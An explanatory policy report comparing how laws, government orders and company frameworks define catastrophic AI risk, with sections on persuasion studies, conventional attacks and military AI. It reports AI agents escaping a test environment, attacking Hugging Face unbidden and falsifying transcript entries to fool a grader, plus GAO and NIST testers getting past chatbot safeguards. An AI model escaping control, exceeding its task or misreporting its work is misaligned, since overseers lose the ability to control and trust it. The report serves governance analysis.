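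Governance has the largest gap between companies' median and best scores. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was also zero, though Anthropic scored 75%. Banks and airlines have long used this kind of oversight, so AI companies could adopt it without first solving a scientific problem.

Like Wang and colleagues' scores, the grades measure what companies publish rather than what they do. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they check whether a commitment exists without assessing its quality, and that scoring involves judgement. Their benchmark comes from an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study. Different criteria or weights could change the overall percentages, but the auditors and risk limits would still be missing. Anthropic's 34% is for a policy that the company replaced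 two months later.

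## How governments and laws define the categories

California now requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. All three define the risks a framework must cover but let each company set its own thresholds. When New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the state's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million from a large developer that breaks its framework, and up to $3 million for each later violation. The wording of a risk category matters more under these laws than it did when companies only made voluntary promises.

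### Biden's order of 2023

The federal government had written an earlier definition. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, opened with a broad list of harms that included fraud, discrimination, disinformation and lost jobs as well as risks to national security. It also defined a narrower class of "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models with seriously dangerous uses. NTIA, an agency of the Commerce Department, lists the three capabilities that the order gave as examples:

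- Making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons.
- Enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets.
- Evading human control or oversight through deception or concealment.

A model with one of these capabilities met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop people from using that capability. Companies' capability thresholds work the same way, and companies assess the safeguards in a separate, second step. The order also went further than the commitments companies had made to the White House three months earlier, because it included nuclear weapons and referred directly to the evasion of human control.

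President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The definition no longer has legal force, but its three subjects recur in later European and state texts.

### The EU's four systemic risks

The EU's AI Act defines a "systemic risk" as one that comes specifically from the abilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. That leaves a developer with little idea of what to test. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI) is more concrete, with four risks that signatories have to assess:

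- CBRN: enabling attacks or accidents, for example by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious people or increasing the harm they could do.
- Loss of control: people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence: enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: enabling someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

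The first item includes accidents, so it would cover a well-meaning scientist who releases a pathogen after following a model's bad advice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers must always assess the four risks and must also look for other systemic risks. The code's examples of where to look include major accidents, damage to the environment, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material.

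A separate part of the code lists possible sources of systemic risk: 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies of models and 13 other factors, such as how a company releases a model. The list includes automated AI R&D, as a capability, and the theft of a model's weights. A company that follows the code may therefore have to examine both, although neither is among the four headline risks.

The code also defines the attackers companies should consider when protecting their models' weights. "Non-state external threats" are groups roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with no access to the company at the start. This definition excludes the state hackers that RAND's two highest security levels are designed to withstand. "Insider threats" include disgruntled employees, spies, and AI models that copy themselves out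 of secure storage.

The code describes features that make a risk more serious, such as speed, irreversibility and the ability of a few people to cause disproportionate harm, but it gives no figure for how much damage makes a risk systemic. Signatories write their own criteria for how much risk is acceptable, much as companies do in their voluntary frameworks.

### One definition in three states

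Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before.

The text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" by both its result and its cause. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

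- Gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.
- Acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- Evades the control of its developer or user.

The second item leaves out cyberattacks that people closely supervise. In the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed, AI did most of the work, but people chose the targets and made four to six decisions in each intrusion. If a similar campaign caused $1 billion in damage, a court would have to decide whether those few decisions amounted to meaningful supervision.

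Suppose 60 patients die in the earlier hypothetical case, in which a gang stole a model and used it to attack hospitals. The attack exceeds the threshold for deaths but arguably fits none of the three kinds of conduct. The model gave no help with a CBRN weapon, the criminals supervised it, and it did not evade anyone's control, because they stole it. The developer would still have to report the incident, because SB 53 has a second category, the "critical safety incident", which includes any theft of weights that results in death or injury.

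The words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up across separate incidents. A thousand unrelated thefts of $1 million each would cost $1 billion but would not meet the definition.

SB 53 also excludes dangerous information that anyone can find in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the law's term for a general-purpose model). A developer can therefore defend an answer by pointing to a textbook but not to a competitor's chatbot. This limits the gradual rise in risk that can occur when each new model is judged only by the risk it adds to what is already available.

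SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. All these developers must report critical safety incidents and publish basic information about each new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

New York and Illinois adopted California's definition almost word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls this a common regulatory template. New York's legislature amended the RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

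| Text | Status | Risks named | Damage threshold | Who is covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Published July 2025 | CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation | None | Signatories that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Help with CBRN weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes, evading control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue |
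| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Same, but a fall in share prices does not count | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California |

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* excludes losses in share value, which could be decisive. If an AI agent's attack did $50 million of direct damage to a listed company and the company's market value then fell by $2 billion, the Act would count only the $50 million. California's law has no such exception and defines property as "tangible or intangible", which gives lawyers more room to argue that the lost share value counts.

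The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 to check whether they do what they promise. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must not make payment depend on the findings. In the version the legislature considered, the developer must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no similar audit requirement in the California or New York laws.

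### Domain, outcome and capability

These texts define risk differently, which affects what a developer has to find out and when. Suppose a company trains a model that is very good at finding flaws in banking software.

Under a capability definition, such as the one in Biden's order, a company can test its model before release to find out whether it meets the definition. The company cannot tell from the result whether anyone will attack a bank, or how well banks defend themselves.

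A domain definition, such as the EU's "cyber offence", requires the company to examine the whole subject, whatever it expects to find and whatever its first tests show. But the definition does not set a line between acceptable and unacceptable risk, so under the code that decision falls mostly to the company.

A definition based on outcomes is hard to apply before anyone knows the extent of the damage. Two careful companies could disagree about whether the same model could foreseeably cause $1 billion in losses. The state laws partly avoid this problem by adding the three kinds of conduct, so developers at least know what sort of disaster to look for.

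Computing power is easier to measure than any of these, and a developer usually knows before training whether a model will pass 10²⁶ operations. But computing power is a rough guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it. SB 53 deals with this by requiring California's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year, starting by January 2027.

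### Classifying the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect. The law applies only to frontier models. If the research model behind most of the attack passed the computing threshold, the law would apply to it even though OpenAI did not plan to release it, because the definition covers developing and using a model as well as deploying it.

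The breach fits two of the three kinds of conduct fairly well. The exception is help with weapons, which the agents did not give. They carried out what most people would call a cyberattack (SB 53 does not define the word), and OpenAI had set them to work alone. Staff had looked at a security alert two weeks earlier and let the test continue, so a lawyer could argue there was some oversight, but nobody supervised the attack itself. The agents also reached the internet when OpenAI intended them to have no access, which looks like evading their developer's control. OpenAI might reply that the agents used gaps in a badly sealed test environment and that staff could have switched them off.

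The damage is far below the threshold. Nobody has reported a death, an injury or a loss close to $1 billion. The four private code repositories that the agents downloaded could count as intangible property, but would have to be extraordinarily valuable to change the result. The law firm Baker Botts says in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that no incident the leading AI companies have recently disclosed caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths.

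The breach was therefore not a catastrophe in the legal sense, but it is still relevant to catastrophic risk, which concerns possible future harm. OpenAI has to consider whether the same behaviour could foreseeably cause a disaster, for instance if the agents' target controlled a power grid. SB 53 requires large developers to assess the risks of using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must send a summary of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

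Whether OpenAI had to report the breach itself depends on the definition of a critical safety incident. There are four kinds:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

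SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report an attack by about 700 agents on another company. Only one of the law's categories of reportable incident could apply, which covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. The category has an exception for tests designed to bring out such deception, but the test in July measured hacking, so the exception probably would not help OpenAI. Some of the agents did falsify entries in their transcripts, but only in small tests, and the reasoning that investigators read was about fooling an automated grader, not people. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether this was deception of the developer and whether it showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

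If the duty did apply, the deadline would depend on the state. OpenAI connected the breach to its own agents on 20 July. California allows 15 days from discovery, so a report would have been due by 4 August. The New York and Illinois laws allow 72 hours, so a report would have been due by 23 July if they had been in force. The 72 hours can also start before a company is certain, once it knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

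The EU's list fits the breach more easily. Loss of control requires only that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and OpenAI failed to direct its agents reliably. The breach also resembles cyber offence, since the code gives automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities as examples. It fits that category less closely, because the category concerns models that enable attacks and no human attacker was using the agents. The other two risks do not fit.

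In the European code, by contrast, the four risks determine what a company must assess in advance. The code treats "serious incidents" separately, and it uses the term "near miss" for an event that could have become a serious incident but did not.

### Federal orders in June 2026

President Trump's order of 2 June covers only cyber capabilities, one of the three capabilities in Biden's order. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the NSA uses a classified assessment of AI systems' advanced cyber capabilities to decide which are "covered frontier models". A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. Outsiders cannot check the threshold because the testing process is secret.

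The developer of a covered model can voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licences or compulsory approval before release. It also directs prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. This clearly covers a criminal who uses a chatbot to do so, but it is less clear whether it covers a company whose AI agents break in without being instructed to.

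The government soon took compulsory action through export controls. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) describes the directive against foreign users that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, the directive came three days after the models launched on 9 June, cited national security powers, and applied even to the company's foreign employees.

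Anthropic understood the government to be concerned about a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards. It disputed that this justified the directive, saying the reported technique involved minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could identify. If this account is right, the models' marginal risk was small, but the account comes from the company that lost business because of the directive.

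An export control restricts access by nationality rather than by type of harm. It would have stopped a British hospital from using Fable 5 to check its software, but would not by itself have stopped an American criminal from using the model. The directive and the June order are legally compatible, since the order only ruled out using its own provisions to create a licensing system. Under the two together, developers had a voluntary process for new models but could face a compulsory order soon after release.

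### Government institutes and intelligence services

The British and American institutes that test AI models both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. Both cover cyberattacks and chemical and biological dangers. The UK AI Security Institute also covers loss of control and crimes such as fraud, but neither was among the examples in the announcement of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed CAISSI). The American center also looks for backdoors in foreign adversaries' AI systems, so it considers where a system comes from as well as what it can do.

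MI5, Britain's domestic security service, sorts AI risks by whether people or AI itself causes them. In a speech on 13 October 2026, its director general, Ken McCallum, separated misuse by human adversaries from "the potential risks posed by AI itself", which he linked to the alignment problem. LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* reports that he also separated harms that have already happened from those that have not. He said AI is already speeding up the contest between hackers and defenders and can produce propaganda tailored to one person. MI5 has caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack.

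McCallum gave the greatest weight to the use of AI for biological weapons, which has not yet happened. He described two dangers: people with little skill gaining access to dangerous knowledge, and AI generating new pathogens. These correspond closely to Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds, though MI5 separates them for a different reason. He said many terrorists had long wanted chemical, biological or radiological weapons but had found them hard to get, so for MI5 the first danger concerns people whose intent is already known.

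He also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre at MI5's headquarters, which works with the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre. CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* quotes him as saying that the centre's assessments "separate the bluster from the realities". An intelligence service can add evidence of who is trying to use AI for an attack and how far they have got, a part of the threat model that laboratory capability tests cannot supply.

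China's AI Safety Governance Framework sorts risks by where they arise. A national cybersecurity standards committee issued it in 2024 and revised it in September 2025. The revised version separates risks in the technology itself, such as flawed models, from risks in how people use it and from wider effects on society. The framework covers help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and the loss of human control, as well as many less extreme harms. It is guidance and sets no damage threshold like California's.

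### Proposals for new American laws

In 2026, companies and politicians proposed several plans for stronger rules. The plans list similar risks but differ on what the government could do about a dangerous model.

| Proposal | Risks | Power over models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint, June | Cyber, CBRN, loss of control, AI that improves itself | Compulsory federal evaluation before release, with no power to block |
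| Anthropic's framework, June | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated R&D | Several options for blocking or restricting models |
| Senator Cantwell's framework, October | Cyber, CBRN, loss of control, automated improvement, agents escaping test environments | No release before an independent audit |
| Anthropic's draft bill, reported in November | For blocking: biological weapons, cyberattacks, a model escaping control | Commerce Department can ask a federal judge to halt a model |
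| California panel's recommendations, November | Catastrophic risk | State officials can order an emergency shutdown |

Anthropic (2026) built its June framework on California's definition of catastrophic risk but changed the list of risks under it. The only weapons of mass destruction it names are biological, while the state laws also cover chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. It adds automated R&D because this could speed up or amplify the other three risks. The framework also treats any theft of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. In California, a theft counts only if it results in death or injury, so a company may not have to report that a foreign intelligence agency has stolen its weights until that harm occurs.

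Anthropic's proposed rules would start at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the states' threshold, but only for companies that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research, so a small company with a dangerous model would be exempt. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may need less computing power over time and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities might then make sense.

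Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency is no longer enough and that governments need legal authority to block or deter dangerous releases. Under one option in the framework, an agency could act if the developer's risk assessment or an independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could also act if the developer had skipped a required report or used an unqualified evaluator. To prevent abuse of this power, the framework suggests barring the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk, or requiring it to go to court first.

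The draft bill that Anthropic later shared with members of Congress is narrower. As Baker Botts describes it, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Automated R&D is not a ground for blocking, so a regulator who thought a company was automating its research recklessly could not block a model until one of those three dangers was near.

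Only the Commerce Department could act under the bill, and only through a federal judge in Washington. All other federal agencies would lose the power to suspend a model. If that applies to export controls, the government could not repeat its June directive against Anthropic without a judge's approval, so the company has an obvious interest in this part of its proposal. The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic said in June that Congress should override state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures in the company's framework.

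OpenAI's blueprint gives the federal evaluator less power. CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block their release, as Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology. If CAISI missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The level of protection would depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to keep up with every new model.

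On 7 October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, outlined a different approach in a set of principles rather than a bill. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that NIST write enforceable standards and that no covered model be released until an independent audit confirms that it meets them. Her list of risks includes "autonomous agents escaping secure testing environments", which describes the Hugging Face breach much more directly than SB 53 does and sets no minimum level of damage. This item overlaps with loss of control, which is also on her list, but it gives officials a specific event to look for.

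California's recommendations came from a four-person panel that Newsom set up after the attacks by AI agents. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that state officials would be able to shut down a dangerous system if its developer refused to contain it. Developers of large systems would have to show that they can do this in an emergency. The panel also recommends expanding incident reporting and wants companies to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The shorter deadline would not help with an event like the July breach unless the state also widened its definition of a critical safety incident.

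The panel's proposals would also let the government limit the use of AI to design AI, and would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate their research. Unlike Anthropic's draft bill, these measures would let the state act on automated R&D before it makes another danger worse. Californian legislators could take up the proposals from 7 December. In the week of the panel's report, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, so a court may consider who is liable before any new definition becomes law.

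All these plans depend on recognising the risks they name. Khan notes that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or AI that improves itself, and that OpenAI's blueprint never defines "severe risk". She compares the term "critical safety incident" with the wording of a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years later, officials had still not settled what counted as a reportable incident under that law. A judge would have no standard test for deciding, under Anthropic's bill, whether a model was about to cause $1 billion in damage by escaping control.

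## Risks that some lists include and others leave out

Nearly all proposals for new American laws include biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Other risks, such as manipulation, appear on only some lists. Few lists cover attacks with ordinary bombs and guns, and the leading companies' frameworks have no category for the risk that AI could make war between states more likely.

### Manipulation and propaganda

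An AI model can hold a separate conversation with each of a million people, answering objections as a canvasser would while reaching as many people as a leaflet. A government could therefore use one to influence a foreign election, and a fraudster could use one to win victims' trust. A misaligned model might also persuade its human overseers to approve something they should have stopped.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) made persuasion one of its four tracked categories because models could make persuasive content almost free to produce. It rated a model Medium if it was about as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. A High model was as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", who could dramatically affect elections. A Critical model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI planned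 to release only models that it rated Medium or below after safeguards were applied.

OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April 2025. It argued that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole, and that persuasion did not fit a framework for "severe harm", which it defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The 2023 framework had also used hundreds of billions of dollars as a measure of catastrophe, so scale alone does not explain the change. A new requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy may explain more of it, because propaganda usually works slowly, through many people's decisions.

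OpenAI still bans the use of its products for political campaigning and investigates influence operations. These measures can stop a particular customer, but they do not set a level of persuasive ability at which the company must withhold a model. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion was no longer even a "research category", OpenAI's term for risks it studies but does not yet formally track.

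Published accounts differ on which risks OpenAI's Preparedness Framework currently covers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) includes "harmful persuasion" among the framework's categories, which matches the 2023 version but not the 2025 one. OpenAI has since announced another rewrite, so the category could return.

Google DeepMind took the opposite course in September 2025 and set a critical capability level for models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists manipulation, CBRN weapons and cyberattacks as its three kinds of misuse. The company has set lower warning levels for CBRN weapons and for AI research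 and misalignment, but not for manipulation.

Google DeepMind (2026) calls the manipulation level "exploratory". In a study it described in March, researchers measured people's attitudes and randomly assigned them to one of three groups: one without AI, one with a model that had no explicit instruction to steer them, and one with a model told to steer them. They then measured attitudes and behaviour again. They assessed both how well manipulation worked and how likely the model was to try it, because a persuasive model that seldom manipulates people unprompted is dangerous mainly when someone asks it to manipulate them.

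Jurisdictions also differ on harmful manipulation. The EU's code of practice lists it, so OpenAI's separate framework for legal compliance covers it. In California, a propaganda campaign would not count as a catastrophic risk, regardless of how many votes it changed.

### AI against champion debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on persuasion. Five of the eight researchers work at AISI. The team ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, and registered its plans in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

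Three of the experiments measured opinions. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how much more agreement shifted with each group of human persuaders than in the comparison group, and how much further AI shifted it.

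| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random online survey workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The 56 human experts were debaters, including four world champions. They chose the subjects, got about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before their second attempt, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their own conversations. The AI still did better than they did after this practice, but by a smaller margin.

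AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from how much information it can deliver. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could barely tell when a persuader's claims were false. A propagandist may therefore lose little by using a model that makes things up.

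In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to a canvasser increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. A campaign in the last days before a vote would not need a lasting effect, but one meant to change a country's politics would have to keep talking to people.

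A real campaign would also have to get voters to listen. The participants were paid volunteers, and a typical conversation about policy lasted 14 minutes. Few voters would give a stranger's message that much attention. The results are strong evidence that AI can persuade willing people in text conversations, but they don't measure how many people a real campaign could reach.

On OpenAI's abandoned scale, these models are more persuasive than the typical conversation that defined Medium. They are far below Critical, since nobody showed that they could make almost anyone act against their own interests. It is unclear whether they reach High, because beating a champion debater in a survey doesn't show that a model could swing a national election. If OpenAI had kept the category, it would have had to decide whether models this persuasive reached High before releasing them.

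### Attacks with bombs, drones and guns

In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) found that all four gave information that could help someone carry out an attack. Two produced plans for mass-casualty bombings, one for a drone attack on the electrical grid and one for a firearms attack on the grid. Each plan took less than 12 hours to produce and included specific targets, and three included suggested timing for the attack.

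All four platforms at some point refused requests, removed information or suspended the account, but the investigators got around these safeguards every time. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, one company told GAO that about a third of more than 300 prompts had received harmless answers, a third had been refused and a third had led to something less harmful. Even if the average looks good, an attacker who can keep asking needs only a few useful answers.

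GAO checked the plans through research, site visits and interviews with experts, and judged them largely viable, though they contained mistakes such as roads in the wrong place. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* adds that the investigators drew on outside sources and their own experience, so the plans did not come entirely from AI.

The tests are good evidence that the safeguards could fail, but weak evidence of uplift. Anthropic objected that GAO had no comparison group working without AI. GAO acknowledged that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that its results could not be used to rank the platforms. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* quotes GAO's concession that the details were "not novel". GAO said AI had still done in hours what could have taken weeks or months, but this saving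 is an estimate because there was no comparison group. The companies say their products have improved since the tests, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused the prompts that had produced three answers OpenAI considered violations of its policies.

These plans fall outside the usual categories because they involve neither CBRN weapons nor hacking. A bomb in a crowd could kill more than 50 people, and a long power cut could cost more than $1 billion. Either would pass the harm threshold in California's law but would not count as a catastrophic risk, because advice on a conventional attack is not among the three kinds of conduct the law lists.

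A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center leaves out that list of conduct. It defines a major AI-enabled terror event as a terrorist attack that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, co-author Stephen Casper says the researchers borrowed these thresholds from AI laws. A bombing that an attacker planned with a chatbot would count if it met either threshold. As with any definition based on outcomes, the same plan would not count if the bomb failed to explode. Investigators would also have to decide how much help from AI makes an attack "AI-enabled".

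Casper says companies and government institutes mainly worry about biological, chemical and cyber risks. They have reasons to leave conventional attacks, such as bombings, off their lists. Information about explosives was public long before chatbots, and few bombings come close to the thousands of casualties in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Companies also have no distinct skill to test for, because a model would help plan an attack by comparing venues, maps and dates, as it does for a conference. They cannot set a capability threshold for that without restricting ordinary use.

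This leaves conventional attacks to the companies' general rules and refusals. Casper thinks a full set of safeguards, including monitoring of suspicious users, can make a closed model very secure against misuse. GAO's results suggest that the leading platforms had not achieved this for conventional attacks by spring 2026. Casper expects a major attack to involve either a poorly protected closed model or an open-weight one. He says anyone can find about 15,000 models on Hugging Face that have been trained not to refuse.

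### Dangers between states

AI could help start a war even if every model worked as intended and no terrorist used one. If a government announces that its AI system can find a rival's hidden missiles, the rival cannot inspect the system, so it may assume that it works and prepare to launch its missiles sooner in a crisis. The danger comes from what the rival believes, so it would exist even if the system could not find any missiles.

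The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes the risks of military AI, drawing on workshops with more than 300 people. Governments have reason to exaggerate their military AI to deter enemies, and to hide it to keep an advantage. Outsiders cannot easily verify a government's promise that no attack will go ahead without a person's approval, because they cannot see how officers use the system. Fear of falling behind may also lead armed forces to adopt AI before they have tested it properly.

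AI could also feed bad information into decisions about nuclear weapons. An enemy might corrupt the data used to train an early-warning system, and the error might stay hidden until a crisis. If the system then falsely reported an attack, officers might trust the report because the system was fast and seemed objective. They would also have less time to question the report if the system was closely connected to other military systems. Even a suspicion of tampering could make leaders doubt a correct warning.

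These scenarios rest largely on theory and on experience with other technology. The Federation of American Scientists knows of few, if any, cases of AI supporting decisions in a nuclear or near-nuclear crisis. With so little evidence, nobody can say how likely the scenarios are, and a government cannot show that its system would work in such a crisis.

Companies' lists almost entirely omit the risk of AI influencing decisions to use nuclear weapons. The nuclear risks they do include involve help with obtaining or building a weapon, which OpenAI studies as a research category. A model that can't help someone build a bomb could still give a general bad advice about whether to use one.

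A company could test some parts of the problem, such as how a model responds to false radar data or how often it recommends escalation in a simulated crisis. But the Federation of American Scientists treats risk as threat multiplied by vulnerability and consequence. Threat includes people's intentions as well as their capabilities, so a model test measures only part of one factor. Such a test cannot show whether officers will question the model's advice or what a rival government thinks the model can do. Improving the model could also increase the risk, since a rival would have more to fear from a system that finds missiles more accurately.

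The Federation therefore recommends measures for the institutions that use AI, such as independent review, records of how officials use a system, and tests with the people who will operate it. Governments would have to do most of this. A company's framework can reasonably leave the main responsibility to them, but a government that copies a company's list would miss some dangers that only it can manage.

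### Is "security" the right frame?

Some critics think the focus on weapons and attacks draws attention away from discrimination, loss of privacy and lost jobs. They can cite changes in government policy. The UK's institute excluded bias from the risks it studies when it changed "safety" to "security" in its name. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove the terms "misinformation" and "diversity, equity, and inclusion" from its AI risk framework.

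In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days trying to make AI systems spread disinformation, leak private data or encourage unhealthy emotional bonds with users. They found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, NIST never published the results, reportedly to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration.

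A short list of extreme dangers does not have to replace work on other harms, because different teams can do both. Google describes its framework as an addition to its other responsibility work, and Bengio and colleagues cover jobs and cyberattacks in the same report. Politics may also explain more than the security framing does. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been very difficult under Biden too.

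This reply works only if someone is still doing the other work and has the power to act on it. A company's framework gives it a reason to delay a model that crosses a weapons threshold, but not to delay one that treats job applicants unfairly. Government institutes also have limited staff. The objection is therefore strongest when an agency drops a subject and nobody else takes it up.

Critics also say that security lists present familiar risks as new. People made bombs, spread propaganda and broke into computers long before AI. The Federation of American Scientists describes a "mirage" view of AI, whose supporters think the technology is overhyped and worry that exaggerated claims will distract policymakers. GAO's statement that the details in its attack plans were not novel partly supports this criticism.

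A familiar danger can still grow if AI makes it cheaper, faster or available to more people. The evidence for this is stronger for some risks than for others. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was clearly more persuasive than human persuaders, but GAO's tests do not show how much AI adds to a bomb plot. The criticism that these are old problems applies least to the July breach of Hugging Face. People dispute whether poor containment caused the breach, but it involved hundreds of AI agents attacking a company that nobody had told them to attack.

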